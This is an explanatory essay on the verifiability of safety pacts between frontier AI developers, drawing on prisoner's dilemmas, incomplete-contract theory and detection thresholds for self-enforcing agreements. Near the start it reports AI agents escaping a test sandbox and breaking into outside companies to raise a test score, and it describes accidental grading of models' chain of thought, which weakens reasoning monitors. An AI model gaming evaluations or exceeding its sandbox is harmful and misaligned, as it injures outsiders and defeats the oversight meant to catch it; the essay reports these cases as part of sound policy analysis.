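# Verifiability and the safety commitments AI developers can credibly make to one another

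## The problem: promises between companies that cannot see inside one another

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The industry calls these frontier models, and the companies that train them frontier developers, or developers for short. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. China also has frontier developers, including Zhipu.ai.

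Frontier models write software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision and have begun to help build their own successors. People may misuse these abilities for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model may act against its makers' wishes in ways they fail to stop. A fairly small case of a model out of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that act on a computer independently, had left a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

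Developers have responded to such risks partly by making promises. A safety commitment is a public or contractual statement that a developer will do something, or refrain from it, even if that later works against its interests. A developer may promise to publish the results of its safety tests, to let outsiders such as a government institute test a model before release, or to avoid a particular training method. For example, it may promise never to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

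Anyone can see whether a company published its test results, and the institute knows whether it received the model. But a rival has almost no evidence of how the company graded that model.

Even the company itself may not know whether it is keeping a promise. In September 2024, OpenAI explained that it left the chain of thought alone because people can monitor a model by reading its thoughts only if it may express them "in unaltered form", a passage quoted by a commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. OpenAI later found that automated graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is chain of thought; RL is reinforcement learning, or training by graded trial and error) explains that OpenAI found this by building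 a system to detect the mistake and scanning its past runs. Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8% of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second separate incident at Anthropic.

Rivals may also form a pact, a set of promises to one another, through a signed text or a tacit understanding that each will hold back while the others do. A commitment is binding if its maker still has sufficient reason to keep it when breaking it would bring a short-term gain. That reason could be the threat of a lawsuit, or the fear of losing customers, staff or a rival's cooperation. Non-legal reasons would often have to be enough, because most pledges so far are voluntary, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White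 House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance.

### Why a developer hesitates to slow down alone

Safety work takes staff and computing power that a company could use for its next model, and a rival can overtake a company that delays a release for more testing. In the example below, two developers, A and B, can each be careful or fast. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

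| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If two developers are both careful, they share the market and the risk stays low. If only one is careful, it loses customers and investors to the other and is still exposed to the danger from the other's model. If both rush, they share the market but the risk is high.

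If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both rush and get 1 each when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess they get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

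Exchanging promises does not change the payoffs in the table, and trust does not help either. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care earns A 3p on average and speed earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, so speed is one point better at every value of p. A promise can matter only if something outside this single table affects the choice, and that is usually repeated interaction. Developers face each other again with every new model, so A may be careful now because B would otherwise stop being careful later, but this works only if B finds out what A did.

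The table may not fit the AI industry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a somewhat different game. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them one step along the race, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency. A player who won or tied for first also risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the task, and that risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development. Within a single round, unsafe development is always better for the player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players do not harm each other in that round. The risk comes at the end and falls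 on the winner, so each player has a selfish reason to take some care whatever the rival does.

Loss of control could also be so bad that rushing is no longer attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and the cost of losing control may exceed the value of winning. In this model, self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium under some conditions. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a model with the same elements and lists four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other will not.

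One change to the table above produces that mutual fear. Suppose a company that rushes past a careful rival gets 2 instead of 4, because the danger it creates cancels much of the gain. Care still earns 3p on average, but speed now earns 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so care is the better choice whenever p is above one half. A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. Many people inside the companies talk as if they were in this milder game and would gladly slow down if the others did. They may be, but a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to talk the same way.

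### From the first pledges to calls for a slower pace

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accept the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promise to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly what the systems can and cannot do. Nine more companies join over the following year.
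- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies from several countries, Zhipu.ai included, sign up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertakes to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, each commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.
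- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a three-step plan for a slower pace. He starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and six companies sign a voluntary White House Accord on internal controls before the month is over.

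According to the employees' letter, no one has slowed down alone because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blogger thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but the signatories agree less than their number suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights personal comments from signatories, including Danny Sawyer of Google. He thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

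In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorts his proposed steps by how much they depend on others. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and he calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. Limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry, some of it legally difficult without government support because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. He expects the last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, to be harder still. Within days, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt such evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

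### The argument for checkable commitments

If developers will slow down only together, it matters a great deal which promises can hold them together. One influential line of thought says that only promises about checkable acts can. Its steps are these:

1. Developers keep costly commitments only if they expect their rivals to keep theirs.
2. They expect that only if they would notice a breach.
3. They notice a breach only where a rival's conduct leaves evidence outside the rival's company.
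4. Internal training choices, research directions and intentions leave no such evidence.

Commitments between rival developers are binding only when they cover acts that can be checked from outside the company, such as publishing evaluations, admitting outside testers or disclosing computing power. Agreements therefore tend to shift towards such acts.

"Checkable" is imprecise here, because a rival may learn a fact without being able to prove it to a court or an auditor. The last clause of the conclusion also relies on an assumption missing from the premises, that negotiators leave out terms that cannot bind anyone. Arms control offers a precedent in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance, but not underground. In Seoul, however, sixteen companies signed a promise not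 to develop certain models at all, even though much of that development happens where no rival can watch.

Each of the four premises has opponents. Amodei disputes the first, at least in part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice attracts recruits and customers until others copy it, and he says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, companies keep some commitments that require sacrifice even when they don't expect rivals to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Amodei also concedes that the race to the bottom is real, and he treats the slowdown, which requires the greatest sacrifice of anything on his list, as a matter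 for coordination.

The dispute over the second premise is about what trust can rest on. If both sides would pause anyway, neither has to monitor the other, because each knows that pausing is in the other's own interest. Experience with the 2023 pledges is less reassuring, though it is harder to interpret than it looks. Nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so one that kept its promise without publishing evidence would have scored the same as one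 that broke it.

One objection to the third premise is that news gets out in other ways. The public knows about the graded chains of thought because the companies disclosed them. But such disclosure depends on the goodwill of the company that slipped, and a rival planning for the worst case may not want to rely on it. A promise made to an outsider is easier to track. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four large developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 Politico was reporting that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

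Engineers object most to the fourth premise. The chain-of-thought mistakes left traces in the developers' own records, and an evaluator with an employee's access might find such traces too. Hardware might go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let a company lock its AI chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. The company itself could not undo the lock, and the device could prove to others that it was in place. Two rivals could each lock their chips on condition that the other did, and renew early, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. But this is a proposal, and the column in The New Indian Express argues that today a data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. The device also would not reveal what a company intends to do when the lock expires, unless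 the company had already renewed it.

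## Private, observable and provable: three grades of knowledge

A company may know that a rival broke its promise and still be unable to prove it in court. Economists who study contracts therefore sort facts by who can know or prove them. A fact is private if only the party it concerns knows it. It is observable if the other parties to an agreement can learn it, even if they cannot prove it to anyone else. It is verifiable if someone can establish it to a third party, such as a court, regulator or auditor, well enough for that party to act.

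Suppose a couple hires a caterer for their wedding. Only the caterer knows whether he washed his hands, so that fact is private. Everyone in the room knows that the soup was cold, so that fact is observable, but a judge who hears the case six months later cannot taste it. The caterer also brought 80 chairs instead of 100, which is provable because the photographs show it. Facts can move between grades. If a guest had filmed a thermometer in the soup, the couple could have proved that complaint too.

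If the couple know about the soup but can't prove it, they can still refuse to hire the caterer again and warn their friends. Among companies that deal with each other repeatedly, responses like these may be enough to get promises kept. But if the couple want their money back and the caterer refuses, they need a court order, which requires proof.

### Why contracts leave things out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it is vague or silent about something that matters to the parties. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists three common explanations: people cannot foresee everything, writing down every possibility would cost too much, and a court must understand the terms and verify the facts before it can enforce them. Verifying the facts is the main difficulty for promises between AI developers.

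In 1988 the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled a buyer and a seller who both know what a good is worth and what it costs to make, while the court knows neither. The court can see whether they traded but, as Tirole describes the assumption, cannot find out whose fault it was if they didn't. It therefore cannot enforce a clause that punishes whoever caused the failure. The parties sign a simpler contract and renegotiate later, each using whatever leverage it has by then.

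Tirole illustrates this problem with a research unit that works for a customer. In a version with invented numbers, an invention is worth 100 to the customer, and the contract promises the researchers 70 if the customer accepts what they deliver and nothing if it refuses. The researchers deliver the invention, but the customer refuses it as if it were worthless. Both sides know it is still worth 100 to the customer, so they renegotiate. If they split the gain equally, the price is 50 instead of 70. A judge would see only the refusal, which looks the same whether the invention was useless or the customer was pretending.

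The researchers can foresee this, so they work only as hard as a reward of 50 justifies. Tirole proves that if the parties cannot describe the invention in advance and can always renegotiate, no contract can secure the researchers more than half of the invention's value.

### Ten weeks of testing

Suppose that developers A and B each promise ten weeks of safety testing before they release a new model, but both test for only three. A hears about B's shorter testing from B's former engineers and from a contractor that tests models for both companies. B hears about A's from the same contractor and from the firm that rents computing power to both.

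Anyone can look up the release dates, so a dispute would be about when the testing began and what counted as testing. A judge would have little evidence on either question beyond the two sides' accusations and denials. The engineers have signed confidentiality agreements, and the contractor would lose two customers by testifying. The supplier's records show how many chips B rented each week, but not what B ran on them. B could also claim that its tests started while the model was still in training, and nobody outside could easily refute this.

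A lawsuit might still turn up the truth, because courts can order companies to hand over records. This works only if B kept accurate logs and A is willing to pay for the litigation. Scott points out in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that legal enforcement takes substantial resources and that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. A also has a reason to avoid court, because B's lawyers would ask for A's logs too.

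### Verifiable to whom, and to what standard?

A judge is only one of the people whom A might want to convince.

| Who needs convincing | Evidence on the ten weeks | How sure they must be | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | Talk from shared staff and suppliers | Sure enough to change its own plans | Test less itself or leave the pact |
| An auditor | Logs and interviews, if the pact gives access | As sure as the terms of the audit require | Issue a finding that others rely on |
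| A civil court | Documents and testimony that the rules of evidence allow | Usually, that a breach is more likely than not | Award damages or order compliance |
| The public | News reports, leaks and company statements | No fixed standard | Stop buying, or press politicians to act |

A rival may need no more certainty than a court does. In the milder version of the race, A does best to be careful only while it thinks B will probably be careful too, which is close to the standard of proof in a civil court. But A can act on gossip that a judge would ignore, so a pact can collapse over a breach that no court would recognise, or over a false rumour.

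Financial auditors work to more than one standard. "Reasonable assurance" means that the auditor has gathered enough evidence to state that the accounts are right, while "limited assurance" means only that she found nothing to suggest that they are wrong. An auditor who gave limited assurance about B's ten weeks might have read only a summary that B wrote. If a pact requires an audit without specifying the standard, A could get either kind of assurance.

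The wording of the promise matters too. If the ten weeks start when B hands its model to an outside tester, who records the date, any judge can count the days. It would still be difficult to prove how thoroughly anyone examined the model during those weeks.

### A way to make the parties reveal what they know

The main objection is that a court does not need to learn the facts for itself if both parties already know them. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that a contract can set up a procedure of reports, challenges and fines in which each party does best by telling the truth. The court only has to follow the procedure.

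A court cannot reliably learn how long B tested just by asking A and B separately and fining both if their answers differ. If A expects B to tell the truth, A should do the same, but if A expects B to say "ten weeks", A should say "ten weeks" too, even if that is false. Any shared lie is therefore as stable as the truth, and two companies that have both cheated can easily settle on one.

A better procedure has the parties move in turn. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, give a small example that goes back to Hart and Moore. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both buyer and seller know which, but the court does not, and the contract is meant to make the buyer pay the true value. It works like this:

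1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can accept this, in which case he pays 10 and the procedure ends, or she can challenge him.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party. He then gets an offer to buy the good for 6.
4. If he accepts the offer, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine of 9. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

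Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer lies. Once challenged, he has already lost the 9, and he can either take the offer, which gives him 14 − 6 = 8, or the coin toss, which gives him 7 on average. He accepts the offer, and the seller collects 15 instead of the 10 she would have had by not challenging, so she will challenge. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas telling the truth would have left him with 0.

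If the good is worth only 10, the offer is worth 4 to the buyer and the coin toss 5, so he refuses. That would leave the seller with a half chance of a good worth 10, minus her fine of 9, for an expected payoff of −4. She does better to accept his honest announcement and take the 10. In both cases the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. This works because, at a price of 6, a buyer who values the good at 14 takes the offer and a buyer who values it at 10 does not.

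Maskin and Tirole extend the idea to contracts whose subject nobody can describe in advance. They reason that people who can work out what they stand to earn can write the contract in terms of earnings and fill in the physical details later. In their procedure:

1. Once the facts are in, party 1 reports which actions are possible and what each is worth to both parties. The contract's formula turns this report into an action and a payment.
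2. Party 2 accepts the report, and the parties carry out the result, or challenges it. A challenge costs party 1 a large fine, P, which goes to party 2.
3. Party 2 may challenge the list of actions by naming a possible action that party 1 left out or an impossible one that it included. A court can check this directly.
4. Party 2 may instead challenge what party 1 claimed about its own earnings. Suppose party 1 reported that an action was worth 50 to it when the truth is 80. Party 2 offers a choice between the action and 51 in cash. Party 1 prefers the action, which proves that the report was too low. If party 1's choice fits its report, the challenge fails and party 2 must pay 2P to a third party.
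5. Party 2 may also claim that party 1 misreported party 2's earnings. It then states its own figures and gives up the fine it received. Party 1 can let those figures stand or pay party 2 back in kind, by putting it through the same sort of test.

The court needs only a record of what each party reported, chose and paid, and doesn't have to know what anything is worth. The parties may never have to go through the full procedure. Maskin and Tirole add an opening round in which party 1 proposes a single action, and party 2 either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Both can predict how the procedure would end, so party 1 proposes something close to the right action and party 2 accepts.

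### What the procedure cannot get out of the past

Maskin and Tirole identify a difficulty that applies to the ten weeks of testing. Their procedure catches a liar by offering a choice that honest and dishonest parties would make differently. This works for a buyer because the value of the good still affects what he wants. But testing is over by the time anyone asks about it, and B would want to avoid a fine just as much after three weeks as after ten, so B would make the same choice either way.

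Maskin and Tirole illustrate the problem with a worker who makes a widget that comes out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the colour. A contract that pays only for blue widgets would be ideal if the parties had thought of it and a court could see the colour. If they hadn't thought of it, no procedure could get them to reveal the colour afterwards, because neither party's preferences depend on it. More generally, if two situations leave both parties with the same preferences over everything that can still happen, any game of reports and fines plays out the same way in both.

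Testing does affect what a developer wants, since a poorly tested model is more likely to cause expensive damage. A procedure could use this. Suppose B would expect its model to cause $5 million in damage after ten weeks of testing, and $20 million after only three. When challenged, B must either pay $10 million or accept liability for all the damage its model does in the first year. B will accept liability if it tested for ten weeks and pay if it tested for three.

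But this choice would reveal how dangerous B thinks its model is, not how long B tested it. A developer that felt confident after three weeks of testing would pass, while one that found something alarming after ten weeks would fail. Liability also means little for the worst accidents, which could cost far more than any company owns.

### Would the parties go through with it?

The procedure depends on threats that neither party wants carried out. In Maskin and Tirole's version, a failed challenge sends 2P to a third party. The two parties could then sign a new contract to share the money instead. Party 1 would probably get some of it, so it might deliberately make a valid challenge fail. Party 2 would then be foolish to challenge.

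The same weakness is worse in the ten-week example, because both developers are guilty. If each developer pays its fine to the other, the fines cancel out. If the fines go to a third party, both developers gain by agreeing to drop their challenges.

Maskin and Tirole doubt that renegotiation is unavoidable. The parties could register their contract publicly and carry out the procedure in front of an arbitrator. They could also agree that whoever produces evidence of a secret second contract collects a large penalty from the other party, which would give each a reason to reveal any side deal. For cases where renegotiation is possible, Maskin and Tirole replace the fine for a failed challenge with a gamble paid to the other party. The gamble is designed so that the receiver is indifferent to it but the payer would give up a lot to avoid it. This works if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse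 and fines can be arbitrarily large. Maskin and Tirole still acknowledge that renegotiation is common in practice.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered with a model meant to put the idea of incomplete contracts on rigorous foundations by combining renegotiation with complexity. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) analyzes a related case, in which only one of many possible trades will turn out to be worthwhile and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. As the number of possible trades grows, even the best long-term contract ends up doing no better than waiting to bargain until the right trade is known. A pact that required "suitable tests" for whatever the next models can do might be in a similar position, since at signing countless tests could turn out to matter.

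Lyon and Rasmusen (2001) dispute this result in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*. They argue that Hart and Moore implicitly assume one party can extort money by threatening to do something that hurts both. They show that without this assumption, a simple contract giving the buyer an option to purchase achieves the best possible outcome, however complex the environment. Whether AI developers could make such threats is debatable. A threat to release a model after three weeks may be believable, because the company making it might profit from carrying it out.

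### What a little doubt does

Aghion and colleagues challenge a different assumption, that each party knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They return to the good worth 14 or 10 and give each side a signal of its value that is almost always right. The buyer's signal is more reliable than the seller's, so when the signals disagree, the buyer's is probably right.

Suppose the buyer always told the truth. The seller has a signal that the good is worth 14, and the buyer announces "low". She concludes that he received a low signal. If the two values were equally likely to begin with and the model's error rate is 1%, she now thinks it more than 99% likely that the good is worth only 10. A challenge would probably cost her the fine, so she doesn't make one. The buyer can predict this, so when his own signal is high he announces "low" and pays 10 for something worth about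 14. Always telling the truth is therefore not stable, however small the error rate. The model also has no stable pattern in which the parties sometimes lie or sometimes fail to challenge, but do so less and less as the errors shrink.

With slightly different errors, the outcome of the example is even worse. The buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges, because she expects that he would then refuse the offer of 6.

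This is very close to the situation of A and B. B knows exactly how long it tested. A has the word of a contractor who may have seen only part of the work. If A believes that B generally tells the truth, B's report of ten weeks of testing should make A doubt the contractor.

Aghion and colleagues prove something similar for all procedures in which the parties move in turn, if the contract's goal lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. Roughly, this property requires that an outcome that is right in one situation also be right in any other where nobody likes it less. A price of 10 is right if the good is worth 10 and wrong if it is worth 14, yet the buyer likes that price no less in the second case. A pact that fines only those who cheat seems to fail in the same way. Paying no fine is right after ten weeks of testing and wrong after three, but B likes it equally well in both cases.

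How much this matters depends on the kind of doubt. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (Eccles and Wegner, 2016) assumes that each party is certain of its own preferences and almost certain of the other's. Under that assumption, two-stage procedures always still work, while longer ones often fail. The buyer example has three stages: an announcement, a challenge and a choice.

These procedures can fail even when both sides know exactly what a good is worth. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested one on buyers and sellers in a laboratory, and it failed to bring out the truth in a substantial number of such cases. Companies have lawyers and more time to think than participants in an experiment, but they would also be dealing with facts much less clear than the value of an imaginary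 good.

### What AI developers would need

Some of the conditions for such a procedure are institutional. A and B would need an arbitrator whose rulings hold in every country where they operate, and a legal basis for a pact between competitors. They would have to deposit large sums in advance, since a fine must exceed whatever a company gains by releasing its model seven weeks early. They would also have to be unable to cancel the fines by mutual consent, which may require giving a third party, such as a regulator, the right to demand payment.

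Rivalry creates a further problem. Maskin and Tirole assume that each party cares about the action and its own money, not about how much the other party pays. But A and B compete for customers, and a fine that weakens A may help B. In the earlier choice between paying 10 million dollars and accepting liability for 20 million, B may accept liability simply to hurt A, if doing so makes the challenge fail and A must then pay 500 million. Larger fines make this worse, but the procedure needs large fines. To prevent this, the damage to B would have to grow along with the fine, or the money would have to go somewhere that leaves the balance between the two companies unchanged.

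The agreement would also have to cover something that still affects what a developer wants when the questioning begins. A promise about how safe a released model is comes closer to meeting this requirement than a promise about how long the company tested it.

Shared knowledge may be the hardest condition to meet. A would have to know what B did almost as well as B does, and B would have to know that A knows. Rumours from former staff are not enough, and neither is the account of a contractor who saw half the work. A would need something like regular access to B's testing logs. If B would give a rival that much access, it could give the same access to an auditor, who could report how long the tests took.

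## How likely detection must be for a pact to hold

If A and B expect to keep dealing with each other, they can punish each other's breaches without a court, but only the breaches they notice. This is why the argument's second premise makes trust between developers depend on detection. A short calculation shows how likely detection must be for a pact to hold.

### The cost of getting caught

Each period runs from one model release to the next. Each developer earns c per period while both comply. A developer that secretly breaks the pact earns d, which is more than c. The other notices with probability p in each period of the breach. Once that happens, the pact collapses for good, and each earns n per period, which is less than c. Developers weight the next period by δ (delta) relative to the current one. At δ = 0.8, earning 10 next period is worth as much as earning 8 now.

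Suppose B thinks about breaking the pact for one period:

1. B gains d − c at once.
2. If A notices, B loses c − n in every later period. A loss of 1 in every later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on today, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The whole loss is therefore δ(c − n)/(1 − δ).
3. B suffers this loss only with probability p, so it complies if d − c is no greater than p × δ(c − n)/(1 − δ).

Solving for p gives the condition for the pact to hold:

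p ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − n))

A plan to cheat in every period until caught leads to the same condition, because B faces the same choice again each time.

If B earns c = 10 per period under the pact, d = 14 in a period when it cheats, and n = 6 per period after the pact collapses, it gains 4 by cheating and loses 4 in each period after a collapse. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, that future loss is worth 16 today, so A must detect cheating with a probability of at least 4/16, or 0.25, for the pact to hold. At δ = 0.9 the loss is worth 36, and a probability of about 0.11 is enough. At δ = 0.5 the loss is worth only 4, so A must be certain to detect cheating.

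If A has a 0.25 probability of detecting a breach in each period, a continuing breach lasts four periods on average before A notices it, and B still does no better than if it had complied. Partial detection can therefore be enough, even without proof, since A responds by changing its own plans and needs nobody's permission. The second premise holds only in a weaker form, in which A needs a fair chance of noticing a breach and B has to believe that A has one. Even excellent sources will not deter B if B doesn't know about them.

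Economists call agreements like this relational contracts, meaning that the parties keep them because they value dealing with each other again. According to Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (2021), almost all contracts combine this self-enforcement with outside enforcement. The value of future dealing also limits what the parties can promise, a central point of Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). In the example at δ = 0.8, B's future in the pact is worth 16. If a single breach would bring B more than 16, B will breach even if A is certain to notice. A promise to withhold one exceptional model may therefore be harder to keep than a promise to test every model a little longer.

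### When the alarm is wrong

A may also wrongly suspect B of a breach. B might release a strong model early because a research idea worked unusually well, and A might conclude that B skipped its tests. Let q be the chance per period that an alarm ends the pact even though both sides complied, and let p now be the chance of an alarm during a breach, whatever sets off the alarm.

False alarms weaken the pact in two ways. Cheating raises the chance of collapse by only p − q, because the pact might have collapsed anyway. That possibility also reduces the value of the pact's future to B, from δ(c − n)/(1 − δ) to δ(c − n)/(1 − δ + δq). With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, this value falls from 16 to about 11.4. B is then deterred only if cheating raises the chance of collapse by at least 4/11.4, or about 0.35, so p must be at least 0.45. With these payoffs and δ = 0.8, the general condition is p ≥ 0.25 +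 2q.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | p needed with no false alarms | p needed with q = 0.05 | p needed with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | impossible | impossible |

Even a pact that meets the condition may not last. With q = 0.1, two companies that never cheat have about a 35% chance of still having a pact after ten periods. An alarm that goes off as often without a breach as with one does not deter cheating, and it will eventually end the pact.

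Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same difficulty in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep output low and prices high. Each firm in their model sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that another firm overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

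In this model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. Price wars happen only because demand is sometimes weak. The firms still go through with them because each would start to overproduce if low prices had no consequences. Likewise, the suspension of a safety pact between developers would not prove that one of them had cheated.

A temporary suspension would help A and B too, though it deters less than a permanent collapse and so needs a better alarm. Suppose δ = 0.8, q = 0.1 and p = 0.6. A five-period suspension would cost B about 8.5, and cheating raises the chance of a suspension by 0.5, so the expected cost of cheating is about 4.2, just above the gain of 4. A four-period suspension would be too short, because the expected cost would be only about 3.8. With five-period suspensions, the pact would be in force about two thirds of the time. With permanent collapse, it would last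 ten periods on average.

Green and Porter also point out that a cartel might do best to restrict output less than a monopolist would, because a smaller temptation to cheat allows rarer or shorter price wars. Developers could similarly agree on six weeks of testing instead of ten.

In their model, all firms see the same price, so they all know whether the cartel is in force or suspended. Developers lack such a common signal and hear different rumours. Developer A may believe that the pact is suspended while B believes that it is in force, and B will then mistake A's response for a new breach. A shared tester that published its findings could supply a common signal, even an imperfect one. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that public signals can support cooperation between patient players without showing for certain who deviated,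 if some signals are more likely after a breach.

Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) consider players who have agreed to choose between actions at random in set proportions. A single action reveals little about whether a player is keeping to them, so the players run a statistical test on the whole record and punish only if the record fails. One version of the test limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, however long the game lasts, and still catches any breach that matters within a finite time on average. A developer could judge its rival on several releases in the same way, but a cheating rival would keep its advantage while the evidence builds up.

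### Short horizons and mild races

The weight δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next period. In the AI race experiment described earlier, each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last, which by itself gives a δ of 0.8 in those rounds. Suppose B's impatience alone would give a δ of 0.9, but B also thinks there is a 10% chance that the race will be over by the next period. Its δ falls to 0.81, and the detection probability that the pact needs rises from 0.11 to 0.23. A company that is running out of money, or that expects the next generation of models to decide the race, will care even less about the future of the pact.

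A known end date is worse for the pact. If A and B both know which period is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by rushing in it, so both will rush. The pact then gives them no reason to be careful in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

The condition also assumes that a company would be worse off if the pact collapsed. If it thinks an open race would be no worse than the pact, then c − n is zero or negative and no chance of detection will deter it. This depends on how dangerous the company thinks the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* calculates that, in the same experiment, two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. Mutual caution is therefore the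 better choice only if that risk is above about 13%. Two developers could respond differently to the same evidence of a breach because one of them thinks a race is fairly safe.

### A lead that outlasts the pact

The calculation so far assumes that B returns to the same footing as A once A catches it. But a developer that has trained in secret for a year keeps the model, which may help it build the next one. Suppose this lead lets B earn 8 per period after a collapse instead of 6. At δ = 0.8, A must now notice with probability 0.5 instead of 0.25. If B earns 9, A must be certain to notice. If B earns 10 or more, it loses nothing by being caught, and the pact fails even if A is certain to notice.

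When AI research speeds itself up, a small head start can grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A few weeks of secret work near the end therefore produce much more progress than they would have at the beginning.

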